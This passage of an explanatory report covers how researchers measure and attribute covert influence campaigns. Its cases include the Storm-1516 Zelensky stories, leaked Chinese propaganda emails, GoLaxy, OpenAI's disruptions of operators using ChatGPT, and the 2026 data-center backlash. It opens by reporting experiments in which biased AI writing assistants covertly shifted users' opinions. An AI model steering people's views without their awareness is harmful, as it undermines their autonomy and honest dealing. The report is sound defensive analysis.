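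Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman (who also worked on the 2023 study) and colleagues tested the idea again in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Williams-Ceci points out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people already see such suggestions in Gmail, in Google Docs and on social media. Naaman told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that few people realize a model is pushing them toward a view.

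*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how a few suggested words can change someone's opinion, based on observing people write with an assistant that favored one side. The participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from the ideas the assistant showed them. Someone who sees five good arguments for standardized testing and none against can end up in favor of it without accepting an argument they find weak. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

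All these experiments told people what to write about, which removes the step that limited the covert chatbot's influence. Most everyday messages are not about the death penalty. To estimate the effect of a biased assistant on a country, a researcher would need to know how often people use it to write about the issue, which the experiments were not designed to measure. The total effect could be large if the assistant came with a popular email program and people regularly wrote about the issue at work.

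### When people pass the message on

The reach calculation leaves out people who never saw the original message but heard about it from someone else. If each person who changes their mind changes the minds of *m* others on average, each of whom does the same, the total effect is

total effect = direct effect / (1 − *m*), for *m* below 1

With *m* = 0.5, the 0.1-point effect in the first example doubles to 0.2 points. To reach 10 points, *m* would have to be 0.99, meaning that almost every convert makes another. That is rare, but it can happen for a while when a population is near a tipping point, and the reach calculation is then unreliable.

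Robert Bond and colleagues measured this kind of spread in an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 US congressional elections. Most users saw a message that encouraged them to vote and showed pictures of friends who said they had voted. Randomly chosen control groups saw either the message without the pictures or no message. They estimated that the message brought roughly 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through their friends. A study that counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total. But turnout may spread more easily than opinions do, since people often vote together and can see who else has voted.

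### Telling influence from like-minded friends

Without random assignment, it is much harder to measure how far an opinion spread from person to person. Friends tend to be alike, which sociologists call homophily, so they often change in the same way even if neither influences the other. In 2011, the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that researchers generally cannot separate influence from homophily from records alone of who knows whom and who did what, and when.

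Suppose half the residents of a town worry a lot about their health. After a water main bursts, 50% of the worriers distrust the tap water, compared with 10% of everyone else. Nine out of ten friendships are between two worriers or two non-worriers, and nobody influences anyone else's view of the water. A researcher asks one friend of each resident about the water in March and then asks the residents themselves in April.

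| Friend's answer in March | Residents who distrust the water in April |
|---|---|
| Distrusts the water | 41% |
| Does not distrust it | 25% |

The friends' answers predict the residents' answers only because a friend's answer indicates what type of person the resident is likely to be. Among worriers alone, the figure is 50% whatever the friend said. Because the friends answered first, the correlation can be mistaken for distrust spreading from friend to friend.

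A researcher who had measured worry about health could compare worriers with other worriers and see that the friends made no difference. But people choose their friends for many reasons, and surveys don't ask about most of them. Following people for longer does not solve this, because an unmeasured trait that influenced their choice of friends can keep affecting what they do. Similarly, people who follow a campaign's accounts may already have been moving toward its views, so their opinions would have changed faster than other people's even without the campaign.

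The most reliable solution is to decide at random who receives the message, so that exposure doesn't depend on a person's traits. The basic income study did this, as did the experiments that assigned people to different feeds on X. To include the effects of people passing the message on, researchers can also study participants' friends, as the Facebook study did, or randomly assign whole towns and compare the average opinion in each. The basic income study did neither, so if a participant repeated the chatbot's argument to a neighbor outside the study, the results did not include any change in the neighbor's opinion.

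Once a campaign is over, an investigator cannot randomly assign who is exposed to it. The investigator can instead look for cases where something other than people's traits determined exposure, such as a service outage that cut off some towns but not others. If there are no such cases, the investigator needs a trace that only the campaign could have left.

### Following a false story by its words

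The Russian group Storm-1516, which researchers linked to the false video about the Senate candidate James Talarico, left such a trace in its earlier work. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, studied 11 stories the group invented between July 2023 and December 2024 about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife buying luxuries such as yachts, a Bugatti sports car and Cartier jewelry. The group mainly used paid influencers to spread its stories, and a French government investigation found no widespread use of automated accounts.

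Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before the story about the jewelry came out, and it is hard to discuss the story without naming Cartier. The researchers could therefore count posts that mentioned both, without identifying the group's accounts or reading the posts. For each story, they compared the weeks after its release with the four weeks before, then averaged the results across all 11 stories.

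| | Four weeks before | First week | Second week | Third week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X about Zelensky that used the story's keywords | Under 0.1% | 7.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Posts on X about Zelensky that implied corruption | 10.2% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Google search interest in the story, relative to interest in Zelensky | 0.1% | 5.4% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

On average, an invented story took up about 8% of the conversation about Zelensky on X in its first week. The estimate for the third week is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

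Tracking unusual words avoids several problems. Their baseline use is practically zero, so the researchers did not have to guess how an earlier trend would have continued. Someone who heard the story from a friend and retold it in their own words would still say "Cartier", so the count includes people who never saw the original. Like-minded people may all dislike Zelensky, but they would not all start mentioning Cartier in the same week unless they had a common source. An unrelated news event could explain a jump after one story, but probably not the jumps after all 11.

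Studies that compare people who saw a campaign's posts with people who didn't can miss influence that spreads secondhand. According to Warren and colleagues, two such studies of Russia's Internet Research Agency found no effect on attitudes or voting. But the comparison would understate the campaign's influence if people in the unexposed group had heard the same stories from someone else.

The count of posts includes posts that mocked or debunked a story, as well as the influencers' own posts, so 8% of posts does not mean that 8% of users believed it. To check whether the stories had an effect beyond arguments about cars and jewelry, the researchers had a language model classify 40,000 posts about Zelensky. The share implying that he was corrupt rose by about 7 percentage points in the first week, then fell back to its usual level. Averaged over the 78 weeks of the study, the 11 stories raised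 that share by about 1 point. Fact-checks made up only 0.3% of the posts, although journalists debunked nearly every story.

Darren Linvill, one of the researchers, thinks the group mainly wants to change what people talk about. In Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, he says this can be as powerful as changing minds, because politicians may take the conversation for public opinion. The reach calculation leaves out this route. A member of Congress who sees supporters talking about Ukrainian corruption may vote against aid even if none of them has changed their mind. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene linked to the yacht story soon after it appeared and used it to argue against funding Ukraine. However, she already opposed that aid, and Warren and colleagues do not claim that the stories changed anyone's attitudes or votes.

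Most campaigns have no marker as clear as "Cartier". The bottled-water association's personas wrote about old pipes and bad taste, as residents had done for years, so counting those words would mix the campaign's influence with everyone else's complaints. The researchers had the same problem when they measured talk of corruption in general. About a tenth of posts about Zelensky already implied corruption before each story, and some of the biggest increases came in weeks with no new story from the group. A campaign that amplifies a familiar complaint can be as influential as one that invents a story, but measuring its effect requires separately estimating how much people would have complained without it.

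An investigator can still look for smaller markers, such as an invented statistic, a fake quotation or a doctored photograph, and trace them. This would show how far each item spread, which may be much less than the campaign's whole effect. An item may also have spread much further than a typical one, if the investigator noticed it only because it was so widespread.

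## Tracing the change to an institution and its intentions

Counting posts that mention Cartier shows how far an invented story about Zelensky's wife and the jeweler spread, but the counts would be the same if a prankster had made it up for fun. Statistics can also show that accounts act together or that a feed leans to one side, but usually several intentions could have produced the same numbers.

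Attribution means establishing who is behind an influence effort and what they intended. An investigator has to connect accounts to the people who run them, those people to an institution that directs them, and the institution to a purpose. Most of the useful evidence comes from records people made while planning, paying for or running the effort.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
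|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | The institution, unless someone leaks them or a court orders their release | Goals, orders and reported results | Forgery, selective leaks, boasting to clients or bosses |
| Payments and contracts | Banks, contractors, procurement offices | Who funded the work | Middlemen, or payment for something innocent |
| Logins, devices and internet addresses | Platforms and hosting companies | Which accounts share an operator or a location | Software that hides location, services with many unrelated customers |
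| Requests to a chatbot | AI companies | What the operators were trying to produce | Innocent requests that look suspicious, and work done without that chatbot |

### Emails from a district propaganda office

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) showed that the government's secret commenters post to distract the public rather than to argue with the government's critics. The commenters were called the "50-cent party", after a rumor that they earned half a yuan per post. For years, nearly all journalists, scholars and Chinese internet users believed that they argued with critics, and King, Pan and Roberts had believed it too.

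Their evidence came from a leak. In December 2014, an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southeastern China. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for their assignments. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts from the emails and compared them with 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of being government commenters.

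| Kind of post | Accused users | Known government posts |
|---|---|---|
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | Almost none |
| Arguing about controversial issues | 36% | Almost none |
| Praise or suggestions, without argument | 22% | 14% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | Very few |
| Cheerleading | 5% | About 80% |

Cheerleading here means patriotic slogans, inspirational quotations and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. The rumor that people were paid per post was probably wrong too. More than 99% of the posts came from government offices, including the sports and tax bureaus, and the emails contained no evidence of such payments.

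A detector that looked for aggressive defenses of the government would have missed nearly all of these posts. It would instead have flagged the kind of people other users accused, including a comedian and a former chief economist of the World Bank.

Employees might have reported only their most harmless posts to the office. To check, the researchers went to Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and downloaded every post from 498 accounts that appeared in the emails. Arguments made up only about 6% of those posts.

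The researchers also used the leak to build and test a way of finding commenters elsewhere. They wanted to study what these accounts wrote, so they could not use that to identify them. Instead, they chose accounts that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts and had ten followers or fewer. In 100 randomly chosen counties, 64% of these accounts' posts were cheerleading and about 8% were arguments or taunts.

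The researchers then posed as ordinary citizens, praised account holders' comments as inspiring, and asked whether they had experience in "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Among those who replied, 59% of suspected commenters said yes, as did 57% of known commenters from the leak and 19% of users who did not fit the rule. The comparison groups help interpret the first figure, because suspects who said no could be either innocent or lying. The formula for correcting a detector's errors gives (59 − 19) / (57 − 19), or 105%, which is consistent with all the suspects being real commenters. However, only 6.5% of people replied, and the researchers kept the sample size secret to protect them, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

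King and colleagues scaled up from Zhanggong to estimate that the government wrote about 448 million posts a year, including 1 in every 178 posts on commercial social media sites. They assumed that the rest of China had about as many government posts per internet user as this one district, so the total is much less certain than the finding about the posts' content.

They concluded that the government aimed to distract people from anything that might lead to protests. The emails give some direct support for this, since they include instructions for commenters to guide public opinion during "emergency events", a term that covers protests and riots. After riots in the Xinjiang region in 2013, the office reported creating hundreds of posts within hours, on subjects such as local economic development.

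Other bursts are more ambiguous. The largest, of more than 18,000 posts, honored martyrs around Tomb Sweeping Day, when Chinese people remember the dead. The holiday has a history of protests, but King and colleagues acknowledge that a propaganda office might praise martyrs that day out of routine. They could not tell whether the orders came from Zhanggong or higher up, or measure how much the posts distracted anyone. They had the office's own emails but still had to infer part of its intention from the timing of the posts.

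Nobody outside knows how the archive leaked, so it could have been forged. King and colleagues checked names, phone numbers and posts against outside sources, and all of them matched. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, later responded to a draft of the paper with an editorial defending public opinion guidance, which the researchers read as a tacit admission that the archive was real.

### What GoLaxy said it could do

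The leaked Zhanggong emails included the finished posts, so it was possible to check what the office had done. A leak that only describes a system is harder to use for this purpose.

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to a collection of documents in Mandarin, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. They came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute linked to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of the documents that September.

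GoLaxy publicly presented itself as a firm that gathers data and analyzes public sentiment. But in the documents, it claimed it could reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, using a "Smart Propaganda System" called GoPro to target individual internet users, according to a *New York Times* report excerpted by the AI Incident Database.

The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy wanted to do this kind of work, but weaker evidence that the system worked as described, because a company hoping for government contracts has reason to exaggerate. Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson went further in a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), writing that GoLaxy was already running such operations. Defense One (2025) reported that the researchers had identified campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan, but that nobody had publicly confirmed that the government directly controlled the firm.

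*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson, 2026) describes GoLaxy as a firm that "claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military" clients. "Claims" is the right word where the evidence depends on the company's own statements. To show that GoLaxy's tools were used, an investigator would want to match the documents to particular accounts and posts, as King and colleagues did. To show that the tools changed opinion in Hong Kong or Taiwan, the investigator would also need a baseline for opinion there.

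### Payments and shared infrastructure

Contracts would help show whether GoLaxy had the customers it claimed. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how private companies have become part of China's propaganda and censorship system. When a government buys influence from a company, the order, the invoice and the finished work may be in different places, and an investigator may find only one of them.

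Invoices have linked one influence network to AI systems. Politology, also known as La Compania, is a Russian organization that grew out of the operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin, who was also behind the Internet Research Agency. In July 2026, investigators at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner reported invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions tied to a man who coordinated the network's work in the Central African Republic (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The invoices alone don't establish that anyone used the chatbots for influence work, since people also use them for ordinary tasks such as translating letters and planning trips.

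Money can also pass through companies that exist to hide its source. In February 2026, the journalism group Forbidden Stories and its partners reported on leaked documents indicating that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken over Politology. According to Lautman, the investigators named two Russian companies that allegedly concealed the SVR's funding.

Technical records have similar gaps. DiResta (2026) explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns, devices and connections among accounts, while outside researchers cannot. These records might convince a platform that someone ran a network from China, but still not show who ran it or whether the government ordered it.

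OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025) shows how investigators combine weak clues. OpenAI found that accounts writing comments in English and articles in Spanish were active during mainland Chinese business hours. But Singapore, the Philippines and Western Australia share China's time zone, so the hours alone are weak evidence that the accounts were run from China. News sites in Latin America attributed almost all the articles to one person, and some connected that person to a Chinese company. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were of "likely" Chinese origin, but this conclusion doesn't identify who gave the orders.

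Companies rarely say what probability they mean by "likely". American intelligence agencies use the word for a probability of 55% to 80%, and separately rate their confidence in the evidence as low, moderate or high. OpenAI's *Tech and Tariffs* uses words, not numbers, to express doubt about whether two operations were connected. An account in one had posted images that accounts in the other had already shared. OpenAI considered this too little to prove a connection, though it strengthened the impression of one.

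### What operators told ChatGPT

An AI company can see an operator using its tools before any of the output is published. In 2025, OpenAI used ChatGPT records to link posts on X with articles on Latin American websites. Its investigator Ben Nimmo said the company could not have made the connection without those records, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

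Sometimes a few accounts lead investigators to a larger operation. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the website listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

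On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. Both hid behind people or organizations that seemed independent.

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unnamed superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them produce campaign material. The reports described campaigns against Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and attempts to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Work reports also appear in OpenAI's June 2026 account of posts about American data centers. The Russian operators also appeared to control a research group called the Social Research Center through an invented manager, "Mia Clark". She hired and paid real researchers in Latin America, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

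The center published more than 60 articles, many with original research. A search for machine-written text would probably have missed much of this work, because people had written it in good faith. These writers were much like the sincere intermediaries Bernays recommended.

The operation's most successful trick was in Peru. The operators reported that in May 2026 they had impersonated Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report on one such event, and Polish coverage led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring Bandera's supporters from entry, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

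But the operators also took credit for things they had not done. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". Their reports are therefore much better evidence of what they wanted their superior to believe than of what they achieved. The news stories confirm that the school event happened, but the emails the schools received would be the best proof that the Russians had caused it.

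OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a specific group but saw possible links to Politology, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Lautman lists two clues. The operators claimed credit for work that others had traced to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. They also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner, Prigozhin's mercenary group. Neither clue is strong, because the operators could have claimed credit for someone else's work, and an employee, a rival or a curious contractor might ask about Politology.

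Each added step makes the conclusion less certain. Suppose an investigator is 60% sure that Politology ran the operation and, if it did, 80% sure that the SVR was directing Politology. The probability that the SVR directed the operation through Politology is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so a headline naming the SVR would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 such articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a company running a campaign for a client, but could not identify the company. Since the client sets the purpose of a for-hire campaign, the purpose of this one remains largely unknown.

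OpenAI rated the impact of both operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before he joined the company. The scale runs from 1, for material that stays in one community on one platform, to 6, for material that leads to a policy response or a call for violence. The Russian operation got a 5 because a politician responded publicly. This was the highest rating OpenAI had given an operation it disrupted. The Iranian operation's articles got a 4, and its social media comments, which few people liked or answered, got a 2.

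These ratings measure how far material traveled, not whether it changed anyone's mind. One politician's remark can raise an operation to category 5 even if opinion in Peru and Poland stays the same. The politician may also have held the same view before reading about the school.

### The company as witness

OpenAI knows more about these accounts than anyone else outside the operations, but it also has an interest in how the operations are understood. Exposing foreign propagandists makes the company look vigilant. Its conclusion that the operations resembled older ones, with AI making some of the work easier, is plausible, but it also makes the company's product seem less dangerous.

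Outsiders can check part of the account. Reporters found articles by the fake Iranian authors, and NBC News counted at least 21 in one outlet, Middle East Monitor. But outsiders cannot read the prompts, see how OpenAI grouped the accounts or examine the cases it chose not to publish. Publishing every log would expose innocent users, since many requests could be either innocent or part of an abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives translating text and building a website as examples. A better arrangement would let independent investigators examine the records confidentially and publish their own conclusions.

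One company's logs also show only what people did with its product. An operator can plan a campaign with ChatGPT, write the posts with a model running on a private computer and pay for advertisements by bank transfer. OpenAI would then have good evidence of intention but could miss most of the campaign.

### Who can still examine the evidence

Twitter's archive of removed accounts once let outsiders check the company's claims. Between 2019 and 2024, DiResta's former team at the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of removed accounts and coordinated operations. In October 2022, Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, three of which it linked to China and three to Iran. Without the data, the public would not have known that the networks had produced 705,864 tweets, or that 84% of those tweets had received no likes.

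Elon Musk bought the company the next day. In 2023, Twitter ended the free data access that many researchers had used, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026, X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. DiResta describes this as X's first public takedown in years.

By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act gives qualified researchers two ways to get data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

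The second way has been open since October 29, 2025, and covers data that only the company can see. It works as follows in 2026:

1. **Apply to a regulator.** Researchers have to belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. The project must concern a risk to EU society, such as harm to elections or public debate, or the measures against it.
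2. **Wait for a decision.** The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters decides. For many of the largest American platforms, that is Ireland.
3. **Get the data.** If the regulator approves the project, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator has the final say.

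This could help a great deal with testing feeds, because researchers can ask for data on recommendations and on a company's own experiments. It is less useful for identifying who is paying for a campaign, which the platform may not know. The rules cover a chatbot only if the Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine. They are also designed for research on risks in the EU, not in countries such as Peru.

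Governments can sometimes use intercepted messages or informants to learn what platforms cannot, but the United States has closed several of the bodies that used such information to track foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024, when Congress let its authority expire, and the Trump administration closed its successor in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. That August, the Director of National Intelligence announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center as a separate body.

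Supporters of the closures argued that such bodies had helped to censor Americans. DiResta disputes this in the case of the Global Engagement Center. The Center sent 15 tips to the Election Integrity Partnership, a research project she helped to run during the 2020 election, and she reports that it did not ask for anyone to be censored in any of them. She is defending her own work, but readers can check the documents, which are public. Whoever is right, fewer American officials now have both the job of tracing foreign campaigns and access to secret evidence about them.

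### Why domestic efforts are harder to document

Foreign operators can often be identified by their location and language. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators had to hide their location, and their prompts were mostly in Russian. But a government or company that targets its own public has employees who speak the local language, work local hours and log in from the same cities as everyone else, so their location wouldn't look suspicious.

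Fewer people look for covert influence by their own government than for foreign influence. The American bodies that closed monitored foreign influence, and no equivalent agency investigates whether its own government is covertly shaping opinion. Intelligence services face legal limits on spying on their own citizens, for good reason. A platform that exposes its own government may face new regulation or lose contracts, whereas exposing a foreign ministry carries little risk at home.

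Companies that tune their own chatbot or feed can be even harder to investigate, because they hold nearly all the evidence. OpenAI's reports, for example, cover what customers did with ChatGPT, so they would not reveal an instruction from OpenAI's own management to make ChatGPT favor a policy.

Much domestic influence is also legal and ordinary. Companies advertise, ministries run health campaigns, and trade associations hire public relations firms. An investigator who finds a payment to such a firm still has to show that some of the work was covert, whereas a payment from a foreign intelligence service would be suspicious in itself.

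The best evidence therefore tends to come from people or courts with power over the institution. In 1969, an executive at the American cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product", meaning doubt about whether smoking causes disease. The memo became public only decades later, after lawsuits and leaks opened the tobacco industry's files. Freedom of information requests, procurement records and legislative inquiries can provide similar evidence about governments. Such evidence is much harder to get in a country like China, where outsiders learned what Zhanggong's commenters did only because someone leaked the emails.

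Lists of exposed campaigns don't reliably show who runs the most. OpenAI has reported 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, but how many it finds in each country depends on where it looks, who uses its product and how well the operators hide. A shortage of documented domestic campaigns may mean that they are rare or that nobody with access to the records has looked.

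## Weighing the evidence: American opposition to data centers in 2026

Investigators usually find conflicting evidence, such as a network of fake accounts that nobody seems to have read. Probability theory offers a way to combine such findings. The dispute over whether foreign governments turned Americans against AI data centers is a good test case because pollsters tracked the change in opinion closely and several organizations published what they knew about the fake accounts.

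### How to combine findings

The investigator first estimates the odds that the claim is true before considering the new evidence. These are the prior odds. Each finding then multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × …

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a trade association runs fake accounts, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. The investigator then finds a record of the association paying a firm that rents out such accounts. If the investigator would expect to find a payment like this in 60% of cases where the claim is true and 3% of cases where it is false, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds become 20 to 9, a probability of 69%.

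Next the investigator finds the firm's invoice for the same payment. A firm that received a payment probably sent an invoice, whether it supplied fake accounts or ordinary advertising, so the invoice has a ratio close to 1 once we know about the payment. Multiplying by 20 again would wrongly raise the probability to 98%. Each ratio has to take account of the evidence already counted, so ten news stories about one leak add little more evidence than one story would.

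This method gives the probability that a definite claim is true, such as that a campaign caused at least half of a change. That claim can be false even if the campaign had a considerable effect, so a verdict should also include an estimate of the campaign's share of the change, with a range. Many of the inputs will be guesses, but writing them down lets anyone who disagrees change a number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

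### How far opinion moved

In August 2025, 43% of American voters favored having a data center near where they live and 42% opposed it, according to an Embold Research poll for the news site Heatmap, cited in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. By May 2026, 21% were in favor and 71% opposed. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reported that opposition reached 75% in Heatmap's August 2026 poll.

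Other pollsters who repeated their own questions also found steep rises in opposition. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) has the longest series. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reported its survey in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), and Politico's *Poll* (2026) covers January to October.

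| Pollster | What people were asked about | Opposed at first | Opposed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | A data center near where they live | 42% (August 2025) | 71% (May 2026) |
| Change Research | Data centers in their local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | New data centers in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Politico | Data centers within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |

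The levels of opposition differ partly because the polls' questions differed. In March 2026, Gallup found 71% opposed, while Annenberg found 49% at about the same time. Gallup's respondents chose among four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose" (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Annenberg also let people say that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter did so in the summer.

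Comparing polls within one series is much safer than comparing them across series. Opposition appears to jump 22 points between Annenberg's 49% in March and Heatmap's 71% in May, but the Annenberg and Gallup polls differed by just as much within a single month. Embold is Change Research's own research arm, so their two series are weaker confirmation of each other than series from two unrelated pollsters would be.

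### Explanations that need no foreign campaign

Rising electricity bills are the leading rival explanation. Between the two Heatmap polls, the share of voters who blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising power prices grew from 28% to more than half, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. If bills turned people against data centers, the backlash was largely a shared response to higher prices.

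Bills can't be the whole explanation, though. The average electricity price had already risen 21% in the two years before ChatGPT's release. Data centers have clearly raised prices in only a few areas, most notably PJM, a power market that serves all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. Yet voters blamed data centers most in every region except the West, where the oil and gas industry was one point ahead. Many voters must have been responding to a national story as well as to their own bills.

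Gallup also found that worry about the cost and availability of energy made little difference to people's views. Of the people who worried about it, 73% opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who did not. Worry about the environment made a bigger difference, with 78% opposed among those who worried and 52% among the rest.

Local construction is another possible cause of the opposition. As early as March 2025, some of Change Research's respondents named projects in their own communities, especially in Memphis, where a company linked to Elon Musk was building a supercomputer. But in a poll by the firm Milltown, only 8% of people who opposed data centers knew of one near their home, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). News of projects elsewhere could still have influenced them, and respondents may not have counted data centers that were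 only proposed.

Some opponents of data centers may be objecting to AI itself. Miquel Vila, an analyst at Data Center Watch, says in Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) that people see data centers as "the embodiment of AI". But the Annenberg survey found that expectations about AI's effect on the country stayed the same between spring and summer, while opposition to local data centers rose 12 points. Growing dislike of AI therefore doesn't explain the rise, although people who already disliked AI may have started to oppose data centers.

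These explanations do not rule out foreign influence. A foreign campaign could have taught people to blame data centers for their bills, and at least one group of Chinese operators tried to do that.

### The case for engineering from abroad

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described a group of banned ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon". (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) The operators wrote prompts in Chinese, asking for short English comments in the voices of Americans from many backgrounds and for comic strips about PJM's capacity auction, which pays power plants to be available in future years. The comments and cartoons blamed data centers for higher household bills, and fake accounts posted them on X with links to real news stories.

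OpenAI concluded that the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. In 2022, a pro-Chinese network called Spamouflage used fake accounts to attack Lynas, a company that planned to process rare earths in Texas, which would reduce dependence on China. It is therefore plausible that Chinese officials would pay for a campaign against American data centers.

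*All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), by the security company Alethea, covers January to June and describes campaigns from more countries: Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran. Alethea says these campaigns built on "genuine local opposition". Richards writes in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (2026) that most of the examples repeated real American journalism. For instance, pro-Russian accounts reposted thermal images of data centers that the American broadcaster PBS had aired.

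X reported finding about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in late August, and 200 of them, about one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy (Walker, 2026, *America's data center revolt is getting a boost from China-linked bots*).

The claim rests partly on allegations about real people and organizations, not just fake accounts. In May, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that mainly promotes cryptocurrency, alleged that Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and Chinese-backed American leftists were working together against data centers. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the institute offered little direct evidence and that several of the groups it named denied receiving Chinese money.

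The activists deserve more attention than the bots, because people who organize a town meeting can influence a decision without a large audience. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party funds a network of fringe American groups, and that some of them now campaign against data centers. In one or two places, these groups helped block a project alongside many angry residents. Masley thinks ordinary local opposition was far larger. Even if he is right about the funding, it would not show that the Chinese government directed their campaigns, or that residents would have accepted the projects without these groups.

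### What the accounts achieved

Darren Linvill, who also studied the false stories about Zelensky, looked for the accounts X had described. He searched an archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*). Linvill said, "No real humans saw these posts about data centers."

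His search could have missed posts without the hashtag, and it leaves up to 141 of X's 200 accounts unexamined. X could settle this by releasing the data, as Twitter once did. But TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about who ran the accounts, how many people they reached or what the other 199,000 or more were doing.

OpenAI agrees with Linvill about the operation's reach, having found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the operation's own activity. The finding is more believable because OpenAI depends on data centers and would benefit if people thought foreigners were behind the opposition.

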